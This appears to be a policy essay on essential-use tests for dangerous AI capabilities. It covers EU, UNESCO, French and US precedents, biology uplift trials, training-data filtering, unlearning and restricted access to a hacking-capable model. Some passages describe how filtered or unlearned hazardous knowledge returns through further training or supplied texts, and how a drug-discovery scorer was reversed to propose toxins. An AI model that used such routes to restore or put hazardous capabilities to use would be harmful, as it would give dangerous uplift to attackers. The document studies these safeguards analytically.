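Sweden's parliament has used all three exceptions in an act that Svensk författningssamling (2026), the country's official statute series, published as *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål*. The act came into force on 1 July 2026. Police and the security service may use live facial recognition only when it is "absolutely necessary" (as translated in Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*) and the reasons for using it outweigh the intrusion.

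A Swedish permit resembles a Montreal exemption, but it specifies a person and a place instead of a substance and a tonnage. It must state the person sought, the purpose, the area, the period and the reasons. It lasts a month at most and may not cover a longer period or a larger area than absolutely necessary. If the grounds for it no longer apply, the prosecutor must cancel it at once. Anyone the police find this way in a criminal investigation should normally be told afterwards, though secrecy can delay or sometimes prevent this.

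The Swedish procedure scrutinizes requests less than the Montreal one. In some other secret surveillance cases, Swedish courts hear from a lawyer who represents the privacy interests of the people affected. The new act excludes that lawyer, and the court decides on written papers. A judge therefore sees the case for necessity only from the side that wants the permit, whereas a government asking for CFCs had to submit its request to a panel of technical experts for review.

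There is already a dispute over who should grant permission. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor's office that directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to the data. Sweden seems to take that ruling into account by having courts decide when the purpose is to investigate or prosecute a crime, and prosecutors decide on police requests to prevent crimes or enforce sentences.

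Italy gives prosecutors a larger role. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Real-time facial recognition*, police must address their requests to the public prosecutor, although a parliamentary committee had proposed the broader term "magistrate". Eunews (2026) reports that opposition parties demonstrated outside the prime minister's office under the slogan "No to Italy's Big Brother", and that the sharpest doubts concerned a separate article on AI in existing security cameras. Il Sole 24 Ore also found that the draft the cabinet approved on 4 August left unclear when police may keep images they collected without permission. This is surprising, since the AI Act requires deletion after a refusal.

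Both countries have moved quickly from legislation to deployment. Gräsberg (2026), in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, reported that police in Malmö would have the technology in use by the autumn, and McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported Italy's deployment on 1 October. A few months is too short to learn how strictly authorities apply the test. The AI Act requires national authorities to report on these uses every year and the Commission to publish the totals, so a refusal rate should eventually be available. A very low rate could mean that police ask only in good cases or that authorities treat "strictly necessary" as a formality, and the totals alone will not be enough to tell which.

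### Nudification apps

A nudification app turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the first few pictures are free and that signing up requires only an email address. The EU added a ban on such systems to the AI Act in July 2026, and it has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission announced. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

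There is no procedure for showing that someone needs such an app. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through the European Parliament, said in its press release *AI Act* that the apps have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, mostly women. If harm is the purpose, a regulator has no benefit to weigh against the harm and no reason to look for a safer way to achieve that purpose.

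That account fits the apps themselves, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bases its prohibition on consent. It prohibits systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. With consent, the same picture is lawful even if its only purpose is amusement, which no essential-use test would accept. Consent works here because the person harmed is the person in the picture, who can be asked. Nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a new pathogen might infect, so a consent rule would not work for the most dangerous capabilities.

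The regulation makes exceptions to its bans for uses that are needed. Doctors may use AI to generate images of a patient's intimate parts for diagnosis or treatment when the patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. A second ban, on child sexual abuse material, has exceptions that include police work under national law and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. These are in effect essential uses, though the regulation does not call them that. Because legislators wrote the exceptions into the law, a doctor or a tester does not have to apply for permission, and the permission has no end date.

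The treatment of general-purpose image models is probably more useful for thinking about hazardous capabilities. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. A provider may not sell a system intended to make the prohibited material. It also may not sell a system from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain that material without significant technical modification, unless it has taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. The preamble mentions cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The EU has thus banned dedicated tools and required safeguards on general ones. The same rule could ban a product sold for breaking into networks and require safeguards on a general coding model capable of doing so.

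The burden of proof is divided the same way. The maker of an app meant to produce intimate images should distribute it in a way that lets the maker collect and demonstrate consent. For a general model, the dispute is likely to be over whether its safeguards were adequate. The preamble sets the state of the art as the standard, which rises as safeguards improve. The Commission is still consulting on draft guidelines, until 8 January 2027 according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

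The ban will be difficult to enforce against small sites outside Europe. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. The 50 include eight members, all women, whose manipulated images were live, and 22 who appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover those pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

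Open-weight models are the harder case. Under the regulation, the assessment of a provider's corrective measures takes into account how it released the model, and a provider cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. The ban on use applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a purely personal capacity. If a teenager runs a modified model at home to make pictures of a classmate, that is therefore mainly a matter for criminal law.

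### Two voluntary tests

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, contains the broadest need test for AI. Under it, no process in an AI system's life cycle should "exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims or objectives". Anyone who chooses to use AI should justify that choice and the method, which has to be appropriate and proportionate to the aim. The recommendation rejects a few purposes outright, including social scoring and mass surveillance.

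"Legitimate" is a much lower bar than "necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society". Selling ski wax, for example, meets the first but not the second. The test therefore mainly limits the means, and a company that wanted to use a very capable model to write advertisements would have to explain only why a simpler one would not do. Because the recommendation is not binding and names no one to receive the explanation, in practice the company does not have to give one. UNESCO has helped dozens of governments assess how prepared they are to put the recommendation into effect, but those assessments cover a country's laws and institutions, not whether a particular use of AI, such as a ministry's chatbot, is needed.

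The French test is more precise. In June 2024 AFNOR, the national standards body, published an environmental specification for "frugal" AI, the *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*. Digital technology accounts for 2.5 percent of France's carbon footprint, according to *Digital ecological footprint*, a Greentech Innovation page from Ecolab, the environment ministry's innovation unit. Ecolab helped write the specification, and its English summary, *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), gives three conditions for calling a service frugal. Somebody must have demonstrated the need to use AI "rather than another less energy-intensive solution to meet the same objective". The producer, the provider and the client must follow good environmental practice. The uses must also aim to stay within planetary boundaries, the limits of what the Earth's natural systems can bear.

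Ecolab suggests a sequence of steps that would suit an essential-use assessment. A project team first questions whether the need exists and describes how people would use the service. It then lists all the possible solutions, including those without AI and those already in place, and compares their environmental impact over the whole life of the project. For example, a town that wants to count the cars crossing a bridge could use a camera with image recognition or a pressure sensor in the road. Under the specification, the town could call the camera frugal only if it explained why the sensor was inadequate.

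This test covers both the end and the means. The burden falls on whoever wants to use the word "frugal", and the consequence of failing is not using it. To advertise a service as frugal, a company should publish an environmental assessment, the good practices it followed and the side effects it expects, such as cheaper AI leading people to use more of it. These disclosure rules are softer than the test, because Ecolab's list does not expressly include the demonstration of need. Ecolab's follow-up, the *Engagement Kit for Frugal AI* (2025), offers 15 good practices that organisations may adapt and cite in their own ethics charters, and it also puts questioning the need for AI first. A conscientious project manager at a town hall could find these documents useful, but they give a regulator no power over a company that does not want to ask whether it needs AI.

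### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

The closest precedent for a need test on a catastrophic risk comes from American virology. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. Supporters said knowing which mutations allowed this spread would help health agencies spot a dangerous strain early and prepare vaccines. Opponents feared the virus would escape from a laboratory or someone would copy the work. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

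The Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework for deciding which experiments to fund. It applied to research that could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that had been made more transmissible or more virulent and was likely to spread widely and cause serious disease. A proposal had to meet eight criteria, including that the benefits to society justify the risks and that there be "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" of answering the same question at less risk.

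The phrase "equally efficacious" favours the applicant, because a method that answered most of the question with none of the danger would not count as an alternative, though it might under the European Commission's criteria for chemicals. "The same question" also helps the applicant, because the result depends on how the question is defined, as it did with the jacket's function. It is hard to find out whether a given flu virus can evolve to spread through the air between mammals without making one that does, but researchers can learn a lot about which strains in poultry warrant a vaccine by sampling farms and studying single viral proteins.

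The department's review group had considered only three projects under these criteria by January 2023, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the framework. The first two continued Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work, and the group approved both. Three reviews in five years might mean that such experiments are rare, or that scientists stopped proposing them. Another possible reason, according to the GAO, is that the funding agency decided which proposals to refer, and the framework gave it no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

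The National Institutes of Health funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. Officials decided that the framework did not apply because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people, so the review group never asked whether the research was necessary or whether a safer method existed. The framework also excluded surveillance and vaccine development from its definition of enhancement.

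Secrecy drew as much criticism as the definition. The public learned of the first two approvals from a journalist in 2019, months after the government granted them. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby objected in the Washington Post that the government had published neither its reasoning nor the reviewers' names. Outsiders therefore could not check whether anyone had looked hard for alternatives. In early 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended covering more pathogens and dropping the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccines. At about the same time, more than 150 virologists warned in a joint commentary that broad new restrictions could hold back the research that prepares the world for pandemics.

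The White House published a wider policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The deadline passed in September 2025 without one. By July, the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, according to the journal Nature. American oversight had gone from reviewing three projects in five years to stopping dozens in about two months. The case-by-case review, which few projects had to undergo, did not satisfy people worried about the risk, and researchers ended up facing blunter restrictions.

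### The burden of proof and who decides that it applies

| Rule | Test of the end | Test of the means | Who must make the case | Does permission expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU exceptions for live facial recognition | Fixed list | Strict necessity, case by case | Police or prosecutor | Yes, within a month in Sweden |
| EU nudification ban | None; consent decides | None | Providers, on consent and safeguards | No |
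| UNESCO recommendation | Aim must be legitimate | Proportionate to the aim | Whoever chooses to use AI | No |
| AFNOR specification | Need must exist | No lighter solution | Whoever claims to be frugal | No |
| US framework of 2017 | Benefits must justify risks | No equally good, safer method | Researchers, once referred | With the grant |

The written rules nearly always put the burden of showing need on the person who wants to use the technology, but who decides whether that burden applies matters more. The American funding agency decided this for research it had already judged worth supporting, and under the French specification a company decides it for itself. Swedish police have less room to decide that the burden doesn't apply to them, because using a live system to look for someone in a public square is easy to recognise, and doing so without a permit is unlawful except in an emergency.

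The American trigger also required officials to predict what an experiment would create, and virologists can disagree about that in good faith. Similarly, a developer about to train an AI model may not know which hazardous capabilities the model will have. A rule that applies when someone asks to use a capability that testers have already found would avoid much of this guesswork, but by then the model exists and thieves can steal it.

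The American framework was also only a condition on grants from a single department, so a company that paid for its own experiments did not have to meet it. Most virology of this kind depends on public money, so the gap was tolerable. But private companies pay for nearly all the largest AI models, so a need test attached to government funding would not cover them.

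## Experiments on measuring and removing hazardous capabilities

Applying an essential-use rule to AI would require knowing how hazardous a capability is, which bears on whether to restrict it at all. It would also require knowing whether a model without the capability could do the same useful work, and so serve as a safer alternative. Testers can determine both by examining a trained model. The best-documented experiments on both questions concern biology.

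Testers usually express the hazard as uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with their other resources. A model that can recite a virology textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the book. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word can mislead because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. For example, a beginner who trusts a model's wrong answer may do worse than one who searched the web.

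### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the automatic safety filters turned off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

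Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. The virus was a type used in gene therapy that is not known to cause disease. On the main measure, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent) succeeded at all three middle tasks.

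The models seemed to help a little with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled the tasks and estimated that a novice with models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models moderately lowering the chance of success or more than doubling it.

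A regulator could not cite this trial as proof that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is better evidence against a very large effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is only informed opinion, but it is a rare attempt to connect a laboratory result to the harm that a regulator wants to prevent.

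The trial was also slow and expensive by industry standards. One of its senior authors, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can repeat for every model. This depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards after a worrying result, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights.

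The trial examined only one route to harm, in which a novice learns laboratory work from a model. METR considers it much harder to test whether models help teams of experts design something new. Experts are hard to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for novel research, and the research itself may be dangerous. This is a serious gap for an essential-use rule because trained virologists have the best claim to an exemption and could also do the most damage with one.

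### Why exam scores and laboratory results disagree

The models of 2025 looked far more helpful on tasks done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 percent for novices with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports the difference as 4.16 times because it uses a ratio of odds.

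On one test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28 percent, novices without them 5 percent and experts 22 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small for the number of results it reported. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 others with programming experience typically did one longer task each.

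Part of the disagreement with the laboratory trial comes from how examiners write questions. A biology exam question usually describes the problem in correct technical language and includes the facts needed to answer it. A novice with a dish of dying cells may not know which facts matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while beginners often cannot. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new test in November 2026, points out that laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the tidy figures in published papers may miss.

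People also fail to use a model's full capabilities. In the computer study, the models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph, though one might have shown what was wrong. It is not clear that more use would have helped, however, because participants who used the models more heavily did no better at the cell task.

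Many biologists would also point to tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire by practice. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits that explanation. If manual skill is the main barrier, better models will be slow to remove it, and a regulator could be relaxed about the knowledge models contain.

A later analysis of the same trial weakens that reassurance. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. It found that many people with models who had requested the correct materials for the DNA task had also requested others, and then used the wrong ones. Choosing the materials was the first step of the task and needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as having requested the correct materials,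 and because only 12 of them finished the task, clumsiness in the laboratory looked like the main problem. By the new count, only 29 people chose both materials and a method that could have worked.

On those figures, as many as 41 percent of the people who had a workable plan succeeded in the lab, compared with 21 percent under the old count. The 29 may simply have been more careful participants, so the true effect of correct advice is probably smaller than this difference suggests. Even so, developers are working to remove the barrier of wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with badly worded questions. The 2025 result therefore probably understates what a novice could do with a current model, but only another trial can establish by how much.

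*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had already argued from examples that existing models could guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The laboratory trial does not support so strong a claim, but it does not refute it either, because the participants were beginners working for an hourly wage.

Exam scores can still help rule out hazardous capabilities, since a model that fails every biology test is unlikely to teach anyone virology. They can't do this for the leading models, which now outperform experts on most such tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer provide useful information. Recent gains have been concentrated in the difficult questions that seem most relevant to real risks.

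Uplift also depends on what the comparison group has. In one of the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the scientific paper that contained the key method. Novices with models did no better than those without, scoring 53 percent against 58 percent. An error in the instructions makes this result less reliable than the others, but it suggests that much of a model's help is in finding the right source. The same model could therefore provide a lot of uplift to a newcomer to the field and very little to a graduate student who already has the paper.

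### Separability

When testers find a capability hazardous enough to restrict, the alternatives criterion depends on separability, which is whether a developer can remove the capability without losing related useful abilities. If a hospital's model works just as well without detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, the hospital does not need an exemption for that knowledge.

How far a hazardous capability can be separated from useful ones depends on what the developer chooses to remove. Joining pieces of DNA is routine in medical research, and it was also one of the tasks in the novice trial. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made one such procedure 79 times as efficient. Removing that skill would make a model less dangerous but considerably less useful to biologists, while removing facts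 about what makes a particular virus spread more easily would inconvenience far fewer people.

### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. Before training a language model, developers can search its text collection for documents on a hazardous subject and leave them out.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch for *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. In each pair, one model learned from ordinary data and the other from filtered data. To filter the data, the researchers used a small AI classifier to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then removed documents that scored above a threshold. Both models received the same number of documents.

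Filtering reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the share of measurable knowledge that survived was

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67.

Perfect separation would give 0 on the hazardous test and 1 on every useful one. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on ordinary prose, computer code, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge. But the hazardous score fell by only a third, and the unfiltered model had scored less than nine points above guessing, so the result says little about how filtering would affect a model proficient in the subject.

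Choosing a good filter was also hard. A classifier built on a more capable model was the most accurate on artificial examples, but adding it as a second check slightly raised the hazardous score. Filters that removed too much mainly damaged knowledge of chemistry and biology, which legitimate users in the field would miss first.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a larger public experiment with a clearer result. The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) per model. They compiled a list of terms from papers on biological threats and used it to flag documents. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main collection, while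 a milder one used a classifier to keep some of them in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models scored near chance on the harder version of a test of knowledge related to biological threats. They showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense, or school and college biology. However, O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of these checks because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an essential-use ruling would need results for the omitted subjects, especially virology, where a vaccine researcher would notice a loss.

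O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant texts. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best earlier methods. Further training on unrelated material did not bring the knowledge back. Filtering still only makes the knowledge harder to restore, since someone able to retrain a model a little can usually retrain it more. They think the harder part would be assembling good material, which takes expertise. Even a fairly harmless set of test questions and documents on the subject cost more than $200,000 to produce.

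However carefully the training data is filtered, a model can still use hazardous information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. This weakness is less serious than it may seem, because a person who already has the right passage needs the model less. The same property could also make an exemption easier to implement. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a library of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. A vetted vaccine laboratory would then have the knowledge it needs, while everyone else used the model without the library.

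All of these models were much smaller than the leading ones. Small models are too weak to have much dangerous ability, so researchers have to remove something else and hope that it behaves similarly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as the stand-in and tried to preserve the rest of biology. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, hiding individual medical tokens instead of discarding whole documents, so that a model could still learn from, for example, a history of farming that contains one paragraph on disease.

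The effect grew with the size of the model. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Discarding whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing by a factor of about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as chance, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found that the filtered models were easier to train to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model must understand a danger to avoid it.

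That trend is encouraging, because larger models might have worked out the missing facts from neighbouring subjects. But it has been measured only in models far smaller than a leading model, which has hundreds of billions of parameters. The stand-in also shows that filtering removes whatever the developer labels, useful or not, and here it removed the knowledge that a hospital would want most.

Companies have used filtering on larger models but disclose little about the results. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work. To judge what a model lost through filtering, outsiders would need to compare it with a version trained on unfiltered data. A company that filtered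 for safety has a reason not to publish that version, because it could contain the hazardous knowledge.

### Removing knowledge after training

Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive, so developers would prefer to remove a capability from a finished model by unlearning. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up, but not when the subject is harmless.

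Before anyone tampers with the model, unlearning works about as well as filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found similar results for the two methods on most of their tests, and neither did much harm to general ability. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking, an unlearning method, also stopped models from using a dangerous passage that someone had supplied. But its effect wore off quickly under further training, even when someone trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles without trying to undo it. The usual explanation is that unlearning suppresses knowledge without deleting it, so a small adjustment can bring it back.

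The weakness matters less for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, since customers cannot freely retrain the model. Unlearning also leaves the company with the original model, which it could reserve for vetted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions another technique that can produce two models, one with the dual-use capability for trusted users and one without it. Filtering is clearly better than unlearning for published weights, and combining it with circuit breaking gave more protection than either alone. Even the combination failed against someone who both retrained the model and supplied it with the relevant texts.

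### Narrow models and the toxin case

A developer could also build a model for one job instead of a general one. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot write a phishing email or plan an attack. For a company that wants to design enzymes for detergent, such a model might be a good alternative to a general model with broad knowledge of biology.

A narrow model can still be dangerous within its own subject. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that designs antibodies against influenza could equally help someone make a virus bind more tightly to human cells. Some developers of biological models have therefore filtered their training data too. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral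 proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that developers had adopted this safeguard before anyone had tested how well it resists retraining in such models. The filtering presumably makes the models less useful to people who study those viruses to develop treatments.

Sometimes a hazardous capability cannot be filtered out separately, because it is a useful capability with its goal reversed. The best-known example comes from a company that used AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposed molecules and scored them, penalising any that seemed likely to be poisonous. In work published in 2022, Urbina and colleagues changed the score to reward predicted toxicity instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that the system produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours. They included known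 chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

Nobody made any of the molecules, and predictions of toxicity are often wrong. Anyone who wanted to use one of the molecules would still have to synthesise it, which requires chemicals, equipment and skill. The researchers did the work as a warning, after an arms control conference invited them to speak. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* reports that invitations to speak there often prompt researchers to reflect on how their own technology might be misused.

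Drug discovery is a difficult case for the alternatives criterion because a drug-discovery program has to recognise poisons to avoid harming patients. Removing all information about toxicity would make the program useless to attackers but also dangerous for patients. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* lists toxicity among the areas of chemistry that have caused concern about misuse, but drug makers also need toxicity data to discard bad candidates early.

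Any limit would therefore have to restrict the program's goal rather than its knowledge. A company that runs the program on its own servers can let customers search for medicines without letting them change how it scores toxicity. This would not stop a dishonest employee and would not help if the company published the program, but it would preserve the program's useful function, which removing the data would not.

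### Hacking and programming

The filtering experiments all removed scientific knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their success depended on this. Precise facts about pathogens come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and discard. Filtering has worked less well against broad tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost any document. Their hypothesis would explain why filtering for toxic language has sometimes left models no safer.

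If they are right, hacking should be much harder to separate than biology. Some of it is precise knowledge, such as the details of a particular piece of malware or a known weakness in a water plant's control system, and filtering might remove that. But most of the skill is reading a program closely enough to see what it will do with input its author never expected. Programmers use the same skill to find ordinary bugs. A model could learn it from the code and bug reports that make it a good programmer, so a filter thorough enough to prevent this would probably make the model bad at programming.

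The ability to use supplied text also matters more in hacking than in biology. Someone using a filtered biology model would have to find the missing facts elsewhere, but a model looking for a flaw in a program is given the program, which may be most of what it needs.

Repair increases the overlap between defensive and offensive work, because an engineer who receives a report of a flaw usually wants a demonstration, both to rule out a false alarm and to confirm later that the repair worked. The demonstration may be a harmless input that crashes the program, or it may be close to a working attack. A developer could try to let a model find and fix flaws but not turn them into complete attacks. That would satisfy many maintainers, though not the teams that organisations hire to test their defences by breaking in. The limit would also be weak, since a capable programmer can often turn a known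 flaw into a complete attack without the model's help.

The hazard should be easier to measure for hacking, however. A tester can run an attack against a copy of a real program and see within minutes whether it works, without having to keep cells alive for eight weeks. The test can still mislead, because it leaves out alert defenders and unfamiliar networks. Regulators could know fairly soon after training that a model is good at breaking into software, but they would probably have no equally good programming model without that ability to offer in its place. So far, developers of models with strong hacking skills have mostly had to decide who may use them.

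## Restricted access to dangerous capabilities in practice

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public, and gave access to about 50 organisations that look after important software. Later in the year it released a filtered version to everyone, withdrew that version for nearly three weeks because of a government order, and opened an application process for security professionals. These arrangements work like exemptions, because some people may use a capability that Anthropic withholds from everybody else. They can therefore be assessed by asking what need the permitted users showed, whether something safer would have met it, who decided, and who was left without access.

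### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic explained the restriction in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to use the time before then.

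Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls the model's hacking skill "a direct result" of its general ability with code, so the company could not easily have sold the model without that skill. It therefore restricted who could use the model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source code, and to test their defences with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

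The case for necessity was strong, because banks, hospitals and power grids depend on this software, and the European Commission's criteria for chemicals count digital infrastructure among the services that must keep running. But Anthropic established the need for each organisation as a whole and described the permitted work only in broad terms. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account. This had little to do with finding software flaws, and a less dangerous model might have managed it. A committee under the Montreal Protocol would have wanted a separate case for each use, with an amount and an end date.

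On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on each organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures need by the harm that would follow without protection, as Wiggins's strict sense of "need" does. It also favours large organisations. A small town's waterworks would not qualify, although it would benefit if the maker of its control software qualified.

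Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. About 200 organisations had access by early June, so the programme reached at most one in a thousand of those who would need it. Others had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

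Anthropic chose the partners, in discussion with the US government, and also sold them access. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a company that made CFCs could not grant its own customers an exemption. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic's partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and some of them also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. These commercial ties don't show that Anthropic chose badly, and the free credits were generous.

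### How large the advance was

Whether the partners needed this particular model depends on what older models could already do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about writing exploits than about finding flaws.

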